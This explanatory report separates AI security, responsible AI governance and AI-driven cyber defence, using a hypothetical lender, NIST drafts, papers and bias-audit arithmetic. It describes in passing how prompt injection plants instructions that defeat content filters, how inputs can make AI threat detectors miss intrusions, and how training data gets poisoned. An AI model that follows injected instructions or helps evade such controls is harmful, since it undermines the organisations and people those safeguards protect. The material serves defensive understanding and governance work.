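# AI security, responsible AI programmes and AI-driven cyber defence: which risks each addresses and which controls each needs

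## Three activities that share the name AI security

AI security means protecting artificial intelligence systems from people who want to corrupt, deceive or copy them. Companies and governments also use the phrase for other work, mainly using AI to defend ordinary computer networks, and sometimes governing AI so that its decisions stay fair, lawful and accountable. An organisation can do both of these well without protecting its own AI systems from attack.

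A hypothetical lender scores loan applications with a machine-learning model. An outside auditor has compared the model's approval rates across groups of applicants and passed it. The lender has also bought a threat detector, which uses AI to spot unusual logins and traffic on the company network. Then a board member asks whether anyone has altered the scoring model since the audit, and nobody can answer. The auditor examined decisions the model made last spring. The detector is unlikely to flag a contractor with a valid password who overwrites one file during working hours. Nobody kept a fingerprint of the file the auditor tested, so the lender has nothing to compare today's file with.

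Specialists worry about the same gap. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the security guidance that American organisations follow, held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop found ordinary monitoring of networks, machines and user accounts may miss changes in a model's behaviour, though this is expert judgement and not based on a measured miss rate. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the reverse case, in which a technically secure system still does harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions. If the lender proved that its file was untouched, it would still not know whether the model treats applicants fairly.

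A responsible AI programme protects the people an AI system affects, in the lender's case, the applicants. It also protects the firm's standing with regulators and courts. Compliance, legal and risk staff usually run the programme, and data scientists do the measuring. Much of its output is documentation, including a policy on where the firm may use AI, an assessment before a system goes live, the results of fairness tests, and the name of the person accountable for the system. The programme should also give refused applicants a way to have a person review the decision.

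AI security protects the AI system. Security engineers and the machine-learning engineers who build and run the model do this work, and few people know both fields well. The security company Palo Alto Networks, in *What Is AI Security?*, cites a 2024 O'Reilly survey in which 33.9% of technology professionals reported a shortage of AI security skills. The work produces limits on who can access data and model files, evidence of which model version is running, and reports from red teams, which test a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.

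AI-driven cyber defence protects computers, accounts and networks, many of which contain no AI. The security operations team, which watches for intrusions, usually runs it, often with a vendor's product. It produces alerts and ranked lists of software weaknesses, and some products also act on their own, for instance by locking an account or cutting a laptop off the network. The model that detects threats is also an AI system that someone could tamper with.

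### The parts of an AI system

The lender's scoring model was built from training data, which consisted of past applications and a record of whether each borrower repaid. A training program went through these examples many times and adjusted a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions matched the records reasonably well. The weights hold what the model learned and are stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model with suitable software, and anyone who edits it changes the model without changing the surrounding code.

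Suppose the lender also offers its customers a chat assistant that runs on a large language model, which produces text in response to text. The input text, called the prompt, contains the lender's standing instructions, the customer's question and often documents the system has fetched to help with the answer. An ordinary web form can refuse anything that is not a date or a sum of money. Microsoft's *Basic concepts of AI security*, a unit in the company's online training, points out that restricting a natural-language interface in the same way would ruin what makes it useful.

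Connected tools might let the assistant look up an account, send an email or move a repayment date, as well as answer questions. An AI system that takes actions through tools is called an agent, and what it can reach depends on the accounts and permissions that come with those tools. When an intruder controls a laptop, the security team disconnects it. But ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop doubted whether isolating one machine would stop a compromised agent, since the agent may have access to several other services.

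All of this runs on the serving infrastructure, which is the computers, storage and network connections that load the weights, accept requests and send back answers. A lender that rents this infrastructure shares responsibility for protecting it. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the models' owners, but assigns most of the specific measures to the operator. The other parts can also come from outside. Few lenders would train a language model from scratch, and many would use software libraries and data from suppliers they have never inspected. According to MeriTalk, NIST's planned guidance on AI incidents will cover this supply chain as well as data, models, agents and infrastructure.

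### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

The three classic aims of computer security also apply to AI systems. Confidentiality means that nobody gets secret information without permission, whether by reading the loan records in the training data or by copying the weights. Integrity means that nothing changes without authority, whether a training record, a weight or the assistant's standing instructions. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Someone who floods the scoring service with junk requests until real applications pile up has attacked availability, even if every score is still right.

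In security, integrity means only that nothing has been changed without authorisation. It does not imply honesty or soundness, as it does in everyday speech. If the lender trains a model on skewed records, approves it and runs exactly the model it approved, the model's integrity is intact even though it treats some applicants unfairly.

A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a stated risk. The lender lacked a cheap technical control that checks whether a model's weights file has changed since approval. When the auditor signs off the model, an engineer runs the file through a hash function, which turns its contents into a short string of characters. Changing even one weight will, for all practical purposes, always change the string. The serving software repeats the calculation each time it loads the model and does not start if the strings differ. A rule that two people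 must approve every new model version is an organisational control.

The word "stated" in that definition matters because a control can reduce one risk and not another. The hash check reduces the risk that someone swaps the file after approval. It does not reduce the risk that someone added false records to the training data months earlier, because then the approved file is already corrupted and the check will confirm that the lender is running it.

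To know which risk a control addresses, engineers write a threat model, a statement of what they are protecting, from whom, and what that attacker can do. The threat model for the hash check assumes that a contractor can write to the store of model files but cannot change the record of approved strings. A dishonest contractor who could also change that record could replace both the file and its string, and the check would still pass. The check also does not protect against a loan applicant who can only fill in forms. The applicant never alters the weights file, so the check passes every morning, but the applicant may still find a combination of answers that wins a loan the model should refuse. The lender needs a different control for that risk, and the board cannot tell from the statement "we have AI security" whether the lender has one.

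### How companies and governments use the name

In *What is AI security?*, an explainer on IBM's website, Badman and Kosinski define AI security as the use of AI to improve an organisation's defences. They note that the term has two other common meanings, one concerned with attackers who use AI and one with securing AI systems themselves. Their statistics cover more than one of these meanings. They report that organisations that made extensive use of security AI and automation identified and contained data breaches 108 days faster on average than organisations without such tools. They also report that only 24% of current generative AI projects are secured. Because the first figure is about using AI for defence and the second is about protecting AI systems, someone skimming for a budget request could easily use one to justify spending on the other. They also forecast that the "AI security"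 market will grow from about $20 billion in 2023 to about $142 billion by 2032, but do not specify which products this counts.

Unlike IBM, Palo Alto Networks defines AI security as protecting AI systems, and it lists the use of AI for cybersecurity under "common misuses" of the term. It calls its definition industry-standard, which is doubtful given that IBM uses the term differently. Palo Alto Networks' own usage also extends beyond protection against attacks. Its opening definition includes reliability where one would expect availability, so it covers failures that no attacker caused. Its list of AI security risks includes bias, decisions that nobody can explain, and drift, the slow loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from the training data. Under this usage, AI security includes a fairness audit but excludes the AI threat detector.

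Both companies sell related products, so neither definition is a neutral standard, though that does not make either one wrong. Badman and Kosinski's explainer ends with links to IBM's AI cybersecurity products, and Palo Alto Networks offers a demonstration of a tool that lists a customer's AI models and checks them for weaknesses.

In one training unit, Microsoft treats security and responsible AI as parts of each other. It bases its responsible AI work on six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. It also lists "responsible AI concerns" among the considerations specific to AI security. Oddly, it gives excessive reliance on AI as a harm specific to security, but puts an attacker taking control of a loan or hiring system's decisions under "other AI harms". A security team that took its duties from those two lists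 would train staff not to rely too much on AI, but might not take responsibility for a hijacked loan or hiring system.

Governments have added another meaning. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* justifies the new name by citing the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. Here "security" chiefly means protecting the country and its citizens from people who use AI to harm them. The announcement also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported alarm among specialists,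 including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Kyle and his critics could both be right if the institute had done little work on bias before. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

Americans already used the term "AI security" loosely before the federal government changed its vocabulary. A presidential order that the Federal Register (2026) scheduled for publication on 5 June commits the government to "AI innovation and security". That heading covers both hardening government and private information systems and protecting American intellectual property from theft.

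On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The text, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies need not alter existing regulations, contracts or grants. The order defines super intelligence as whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, so if the lender's scoring model was artificial intelligence under the statute in August, the government calls it super intelligence in October. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new legal definition, so the definition may change.

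Researchers already reserve the term "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses people at every conceivable task, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. A loan-scoring model does not meet that definition. In *AI by any other name?*, a note for privacy and governance professionals, Dickey sees a terminology problem for governance programmes but no change in the legal definitions. A supplier's contract may say "AI" where this autumn's federal guidance says "SI", and both may refer to the same model.

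The new names have spread quickly. NIST now calls its centre for testing AI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and ExecutiveGov mentions a Super Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency. Under both its old and new names, the NIST centre's brief covers two kinds of security. It is to help improve the security of AI systems and to evaluate what those systems could contribute to cyber-attacks or to biological and chemical weapons.

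### The terms from here on

With so many senses in circulation, each term needs one meaning. The right-hand column translates some of the usage above.

| Term | Meaning | What others call it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI programme | The policies, assessments, tests, records and oversight by which an organisation keeps its use of AI fair, lawful and accountable | Palo Alto Networks: "governance, compliance, and ethics", as a branch of AI security |
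| AI security | The protection of an AI system (its data, model, prompts, tools and infrastructure) from deliberate attack | Badman and Kosinski: "securing AI deployments" |
| AI-driven cyber defence | The use of AI to find weaknesses in computer systems, detect attacks on them and respond | Badman and Kosinski: "AI security"; Palo Alto Networks: "using AI for cybersecurity" |
| AI-enabled attack | An attack in which the attacker uses AI as a tool, whatever the target | Palo Alto Networks: "AI as an attack enabler" |

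The last three rows of the table are similar to the focus areas of a NIST draft, which Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* summarises as secure, defend and thwart. This report uses "super intelligence" only in official names and quotations. The UK institute's research on AI-assisted hacking concerns AI-enabled attacks. Its work on weapons and abuse images fits no row of the table and is more plainly called "misuse".

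## Three questions that separate the risks

If the lender's board listed everything that could go wrong with AI at the firm, the list would mix unfair loan refusals with stolen model weights, missed intrusions and callers using cloned voices. Three questions sort most of these risks. Is anyone trying to cause the harm? Who or what suffers it? Is the AI making the decision, under attack, or being used as the defender's tool?

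No single question is enough to separate the risks. For example, if managers quietly tune the scoring model to turn away people from one district, they intend the harm, but nobody has attacked the model.

| Event at the lender | Is anyone trying to cause harm? | What suffers first | Part the AI plays | Activity that deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed records lead the model to refuse good applicants from one group | No | Applicants | Decision-maker | Responsible AI programme |
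| Managers tune the model against one district | Yes, the owner | Applicants | Decision-maker | Responsible AI programme |
| A contractor overwrites the weights | Yes | The model's integrity | Target | AI security |
| An intruder with a stolen password reads payroll files while an AI detector watches the network | Yes | Payroll data | Defender's tool | AI-driven cyber defence |
| An intruder shapes traffic so that the detector ignores it | Yes | The detector's judgement | Target and defender's tool | AI security and AI-driven cyber defence |
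| A caller uses a cloned voice to get a password reset | Yes | A customer's account | Attacker's tool | Ordinary security, with or without AI |

Harm spreads, so the table records what is harmed first. A contractor who overwrites the model's weights also harms applicants, but a control has to act on the weights file before the altered model affects any of them.

An intruder who fools an AI detector is a problem for two teams. The security operations team knows what an intrusion looks like, but someone also has to know how the detector was trained and which inputs would make it miss an attack. If the intruder succeeds, the detector raises no alerts, just as it would if there were no intrusion. A lender may not need AI to stop an attacker who uses it to clone a customer's voice. One control is a rule that staff call customers back on the number already on file.

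### Accidents and forgers

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the harm is intentional. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, which preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the paper's account, a security problem consists of a valuable asset, an adversary and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit.

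AI safety in this sense is a property of a system, while a responsible AI programme is work that an organisation does. They overlap where a model does unintended harm, for instance through bias. But as part of its programme, the lender also has to establish two things that it can't learn by testing the model: whether it may lawfully use the model at all, and whether a refused applicant can reach a human reviewer.

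Lin and colleagues illustrate the role of intent with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message m over a noisy line that sometimes corrupts it. She uses a public formula, a cyclic redundancy check, to compute a checksum S = CRC(m), which she attaches to the message. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives, m′. If CRC(m′) differs from S, the message or its checksum changed on the way. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a randomly scrambled message will pass by chance about once in 4.3 billion tries.

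Now Eve wants to change the message on purpose. She replaces "pay Carol" with "pay Eve", runs the new text through the same public formula and attaches the new result, so Bob's comparison always succeeds. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), where k is a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still alter the text, but without k she has almost no chance of producing the correct code for it. If nobody forged messages, both methods would give Bob the same reassurance.

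The lender's hash check on its weights file falls between the two. Unlike a cyclic redundancy check, a good hash function makes it infeasible to build a different file with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so a contractor who can write to the record of approved hashes can replace the file and enter the new file's hash. A code made with a key that the contractor lacks would prevent this. The contractor could still restore an older model that the lender approved and later withdrew for unfairness, because the old file has its own valid code. To prevent that, the lender must also authenticate the version number and refuse any version but the current one.

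Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm rather than by intent. Safety prevents a system from harming its surroundings, and security prevents the surroundings from harming the system.

The two definitions usually agree, but they differ when a user asks a chat assistant for a persuasive phishing email and gets one. Lin and colleagues would count this as a security matter because the user is deliberately misusing the assistant. Khlaaf's definition makes it a safety matter because the harm is to others, not to the assistant. In the terms set out earlier, it is an AI-enabled attack that uses the lender's own assistant as the tool. If the lender records who intended harm and who suffered it, its teams can deal with the email without first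 agreeing on a label.

### Average loss and worst loss

The difference between accidents and forgers also changes how people should test a model. Write x for an input such as a loan application, y for the right answer and f(x) for the model's output. A loss function puts a number on each error, for instance 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong. Governance tests estimate the average loss over the cases the lender expects:

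E[loss(f(x), y)]

E stands for expected value, the average over all such cases, weighted by how often each occurs. When the loss is either 0 or 1, this is the error rate. Nobody can run every case, so a tester takes a random sample. If the model gets 500 of 10,000 sampled applications wrong, the estimate is 5%, plus or minus about 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Fairness tests compare such averages between groups. For groups A and B, the gap in loss is:

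E[loss(f(x), y) | A] − E[loss(f(x), y) | B]

The lender's auditor did the same with approvals instead of losses. A model that approves 620 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 540 of 1,000 in group B has an approval gap of 8 percentage points. Whether the gap is unfair depends partly on what explains it.

All these averages depend on which cases the tester expects. Khlaaf objects that most algorithmic audits examine a system's general properties without stating the conditions it will work in. The paper borrows a remedy from automated driving, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should behave properly. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in a storm. If the lender tested its model on salaried borrowers and now scores self-employed ones, the 5% figure no longer applies to its business.

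An attacker does not pick cases at random. Security tests look for the worst loss that an attacker can cause by changing an input:

max over d in D of loss(f(x + d), y)

Here d is a change to the input, and D is the set of permitted changes, meaning those this attacker can make, whether or not the rules allow them. If an applicant can invent a job title but cannot alter the credit bureau's record, D contains changes to the title but not to the record. The expression x + d means adding a small amount to each pixel's value in a photograph, or making any kind of edit to a form or sentence.

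How close an attacker gets to that maximum depends on what the attacker knows. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and training data, which Tallam treats as the worst case. A gray-box attacker knows part of this, perhaps the design but not the weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The lender's applicants are black-box attackers with very few tries, while the contractor who can copy the weights file is close to a white-box attacker.

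A security test does not make the governance test unnecessary, even though a low worst-case loss guarantees a low average loss over the same cases. That guarantee holds as long as D includes leaving the input alone, because the worst loss on an application is then never lower than the ordinary loss. Both formulas assume that y is the right answer, so if old records wrongly mark some people as bad risks, a model that reproduces the records will do well on either measure. A model can also make no errors and still approve one group far more often than another.

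Good average performance does not guarantee good worst-case performance. For example, a model might screen a million card payments a day and have a fault that 1 input in 10 million triggers. If the payments arrive at random, the expected number of failures is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.1 a day, or about one every ten days. A tester who ran 10,000 random payments would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing the fault, and would need to run about 30 million for a 95% chance.

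An attacker who knows the trigger can set off the fault every time. If each failure lets through a fraudulent payment of $5,000, random failures cost $500 a day on average. An attacker who sends 1,000 triggering payments to the same model in a day causes $5 million in losses.

Khlaaf gives a reason to distrust the figure of 1 in 10 million. Hardware components fail at random, for instance when radiation upsets a circuit, so engineers can measure a failure rate and plan around it. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that remains until someone changes the design or another relevant factor. In the payments example, the "failure rate" only measures how often honest customers happen to send the trigger.

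The two kinds of test also give the lender different evidence. A random sample estimates the average with a known margin of error. A red team that makes the model fail proves that the worst loss is at least that bad. If the team finds no failure, that shows only that this team found none with the access and time it had. Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that the methods used to build confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), did not carry over to machine-learning models. Researchers had yet to develop equivalents or were still working on them.

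The worst-case formula covers only attacks that change the input. Someone who poisons the training data by adding false records changes f itself. A thief can copy the lender's model weights without causing any wrong answers, so the loss stays the same. Confidentiality and availability therefore need separate measures, such as how many people can read the weights file or how long the service takes to recover from a flood of requests.

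### Secure, Defend and Thwart

NIST divides a cybersecurity team's work differently, into three focus areas, in its preliminary draft IR 8596, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025). "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, their supply chains and the data they rely on. "Defend" covers using AI in cyber defence, including the problems that come with it. "Thwart" covers resilience against attackers who use AI.

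Megas and colleagues hold that each area enables the other two. When an organisation secures its AI systems well, its AI-based defences can better detect and respond to threats against those systems. Securing them also establishes the basic practices needed to resist AI-enabled attacks. Learning how attackers use AI helps a team make its own systems more resilient. The draft describes AI agents that map a network, steal passwords and move from machine to machine on their own. A lender that learns of such agents can tighten access to its model files before one attacks.

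The three areas help one another, but their priorities differ. For each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, the draft proposes a separate priority for each area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for foundational, by which NIST does not mean low. Understanding legal and contractual duties gets a 1 under Defend but a 3 under Secure and Thwart. One consideration under Defend is that defensive AI tools handle logs and sensitive data, which brings privacy obligations. Setting the organisation's risk tolerance gets a 1 under Thwart and a 2 under the others. A single "AI cybersecurity" score would hide such differences. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that the priorities are subjective and rest on field observation or expert judgement.

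The draft excludes considerations beyond cybersecurity. It lists insurers' use of AI to determine risk and premiums among the uses that need securing. It can help an insurer stop someone from tampering with the pricing model, but it gives no test of whether the prices are fair. For the responsible use of AI in general, Megas and colleagues refer to another NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework. The draft does reach slightly beyond security, since it covers legal duties that involve privacy and civil liberties, and it calls for users to know when an AI system makes mistakes, whether or not anyone has attacked it. But the lender could meet all 106 outcomes without learning anything about its gap in approval rates.

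The text is still provisional. In December 2025 NIST planned to release an initial public draft, the next formal stage, during 2026. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. In autumn 2026 the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed only the preliminary draft and an earlier concept paper, so the public draft had apparently not come out. NIST warns in the preliminary draft that it could change significantly. A company that copies the draft's priorities into an audit plan should therefore expect to revise them.

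### Should one programme cover everything?

None of the writers in this dispute thinks an organisation can skip fairness or security. They disagree about whether to handle the two together and which should be part of the other.

Lin and colleagues summarise a 2024 preprint, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, in which Xiangyu Qi and co-authors argue for addressing the two together. The two research communities developed somewhat separately, with different objectives and inconsistent definitions. Older industries such as aviation and nuclear power often distinguish accidents from malicious acts, and AI could learn from them how to address both. Qi's group also stressed that safety measures need protection. For example, an attacker can defeat a filter against harmful answers by prompt injection, planting instructions in content that a language model reads and then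 follows.

Trade-offs strengthen the case for treating the risks together. Engineers can harden a model through adversarial training, which uses manipulated inputs paired with the right answers, but Lin and colleagues warn that this might reduce accuracy or fairness on ordinary inputs. If the lender's security team retrained the scoring model against doctored applications, it could lower the model's worst-case loss but widen the gap in approval rates that the auditor had passed. Nobody would know unless someone repeated the audit. Transparency can in turn weaken security, because an explanation that helps a refused applicant appeal may also show a cheat which answers to change.

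Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, base their argument on how attackers behave. An attacker might use prompt injection to get past content filters while also extracting proprietary training data. If a content team sees only the failed filter and a security team sees only the leak, neither may realise that the same attacker caused both. The framework combines 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques with 25 categories of harmful content.

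Cisco sells security products, and it did the scoring in the table where only its own framework gets a "Yes" on all seven dimensions. Cisco's catalogue keeps technical threats and harmful content in separate components, so it integrates the two less than the name suggests. Chang and colleagues include fairness in their definition of AI safety, but a catalogue of harmful content seems of little use for auditing a loan model that outputs only a score.

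Tallam, who is affiliated with the security firm Sentinel.AI and the University of California, Berkeley, argues that everything else depends on security, because an attacker who can manipulate the data, the model or the inputs can compromise even well-designed safety measures and ethical frameworks. The lender's fairness audit makes this view persuasive, since the audit may describe a model that no longer exists.

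But the dependence is mutual, as Lin and colleagues point out. Attackers can exploit a model's predictable biases, so a fairness problem can become a security problem. They also give the example of a medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of embedded bias, which more security would not fix. Security also does not always come first in time, because someone has to decide whether the lender should score people by machine at all before there is a model to protect.

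Khlaaf would nest the two the other way round. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and a threat can count as one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can contain a threat model. A threat model alone is poorly suited to finding the harm that a system does when nobody attacks it. The logic is convincing, but the risk index that Khlaaf adopts needs care because it multiplies a hazard's probability by its severity. An assessor who entered 1 in 10 million for the payments fault would rank it low, although an attacker who knows the trigger raises the probability to 1. Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating the probability of failure in AI systems is an unsolved problem.

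Combining the fields also makes it easier to borrow terms without adopting the practices they describe, and Khlaaf warns that this can create a false sense of assurance. In cybersecurity, a red-team exercise stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a language model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing. A supplier that says it has "red-teamed" the lender's chat assistant could mean either. The lender should ask what the testers attacked, what access they had, and whether the exercise tested detection and response.

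Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, raise a similar problem when developers extend them to social harms. Their scoring systems rate the severity and likelihood of individual vulnerabilities, but a biased lending policy has no single vulnerability to rate. Khlaaf argues that the scoring is subjective even in security and does not examine a system's design.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on the May workshop that covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a single guide with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a Part B on the other harms. A similar arrangement would suit the lender. One group could keep the list of risks and watch for trade-offs, while specialists run separate tests. After any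 adversarial retraining, that group would order both a new attack test and a new comparison of approval rates, because neither result can replace the other.

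## How a responsible AI programme works

A full responsible AI programme has nine steps: inventory, risk classification, impact assessment, testing, documentation, human oversight, monitoring, complaints, and audit. A firm goes through them roughly in that order and returns to the earlier ones whenever a system changes. The comparison of approval rates that the lender's auditor made once belongs to the fourth step, testing.

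### Inventory, classification and impact assessment

An inventory lists every AI system the firm uses, with its purpose, supplier, version, owner and the people it affects. The lender's inventory would include the scoring model, the chat assistant, the threat detector and perhaps a tool it bought to screen applicants for branch jobs.

Public bodies have struggled with this first step. In 2025 New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of four state agencies and complained of "no inventory, limited training, and inadequate safeguards", according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*. New York City keeps a list of its AI tools, and a city spokesman said the March 2026 edition documented a record number. But the city relies on its agencies to report what they use, as City and State (2026) noted in an article on a later state audit. The record could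 mean that agencies use more AI or that they report more of it, and it does not show how many tools are missing from the list.

The inventory also has to record how staff use each tool's output. New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied to hiring and promotion tools since July 2023, covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer meets the city's test if it relies on the output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The law can therefore cover a screening tool at one firm but not at another, depending on how recruiters use its output.

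Risk classification determines how much work each system gets. The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats credit scoring and the screening of job applicants as high-risk uses. The lender's threat detector would probably fall outside that category, because the Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety and rights. The security team might still make the detector one of its top priorities.

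The firm then carries out an impact assessment to identify who a high-risk system could harm and what the firm would do about it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a law firm's guide to the Act, says that organisations that use AI to evaluate creditworthiness must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and update the assessment when circumstances change. They must describe the intended use, the people affected, the specific risks, the human oversight, and the measures they will take if a risk materialises. An assessment of the scoring model might lead the lender to test it separately on self-employed borrowers or to decide against using it.

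### A bias test step by step

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for jobs at the lender's branches. The screening tool selects 60 of the men and 30 of the women for interview.

Selection rate for men: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%

Selection rate for women: 30 ÷ 150 = 20%

Impact ratio: 20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

American employers usually compare this ratio with 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. Four-fifths of 30% is 24%, or 36 women, so the tool falls six women short. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Neither passing nor failing it settles whether a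 tool discriminates unlawfully.

If the tool favoured neither sex, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 3% of samples of this size. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.45 to 0.98, which suggests a real disadvantage for women, but the long-run ratio could still be above or below 0.8. If the tool had selected 6 of 20 men and 3 of 15 women, the ratio would also be 0.67, but chance could easily explain the gap.

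The ratio does not give a cause either. The same 350 people might have applied for two different jobs:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Teller | 50 of 100 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Analyst | 10 of 100 (10%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) |
| Both | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |

Women do as well as men for the first job and slightly better for the second. The pooled total fails because most of the women applied for the job that accepts few applicants. With other numbers, pooling could hide a disadvantage instead. Local Law 144 lets auditors pool data from different jobs and different employers.

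Many applicants also decline to state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues show how much this can matter by calculating the lowest and highest rates a group could have. If the tool selected s of the n people known to belong to a group, and x people gave no information, then:

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

If another 50 applicants had not stated their sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 30 ÷ 200 = 15% to 80 ÷ 200 = 40%. Its ratio to the men's unchanged rate of 30% could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.33. Both extremes are unlikely, since they assume that all 50 were women and that the tool treated them all alike.

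When a tool scores candidates but leaves the cut-off to the employer, audits under Local Law 144 compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11.

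Testing for bias by ethnicity or health requires data that European firms are often not allowed to hold. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows firms to process such data to detect and correct bias when no alternative would work. The firm must restrict access, use measures such as pseudonyms, and delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. It also cannot give other parties access, which could complicate an audit by an outside firm. Testing for bias this way therefore creates a new store of sensitive records to secure.

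The test report should include the tested file's hash, because even a sound test cannot show that the model in service is the one the auditor tested. The report should also record the cut-off score, because a recruiter who raises it changes who gets an interview without changing the model. The ratio would be the same whether the bias came from old hiring records or from records that someone had poisoned.

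### From approval to complaints

A model's documentation records in one file its version, where its data came from, the test results, its known limits, and who approved it for what use. The file should include enough detail for someone who was not there to repeat the test.

Human oversight means that a person can question or overrule the system. Many firms point to an organisation chart as evidence of it, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance staff. IAPP wants to see a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalation, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. Reviewers also need enough time. A reviewer at the lender who has to check 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably approve most of what the model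 suggests.

Once the system is running, staff repeat the measurements. The lender might recompute approval rates each month and investigate when a gap widens by more than chance would explain. These checks require logs, and under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. That may be too short, because if the lender kept only the minimum, by October it could have deleted the logs of the decisions that its auditor examined last spring.

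Complaints can reveal errors that averages miss, but only if they reach the people who handle them. When the State Comptroller's auditors called New York City's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the department that enforces Local Law 144, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department received very few complaints and had not looked into why. The lender should therefore test its own complaints route before it treats a month with few complaints as good news.

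Audit comes last because it checks the other eight steps. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) finds that New York's rules leave much of the audit process to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring decision. An auditor who tests only the lender's screening tool will not notice if interviewers then reject most of the women it selected.

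### What software can take over

Governance software can help with every step, but each step also includes a decision that someone has to defend.

| Step | Work that software can do | Decision that people still have to make |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Search purchases, cloud accounts and network traffic for AI tools | How much weight staff really give the output |
| Classification | Match each use against a list of legal categories | Which category fits an unusual use |
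| Impact assessment | Fill in known facts and reuse earlier answers | Whether the benefits justify the use |
| Testing | Compute rates, ratios and margins of error | Which groups to compare and what explains a gap |
| Documentation | Save versions, hashes and test results | Which limits users need to know about |
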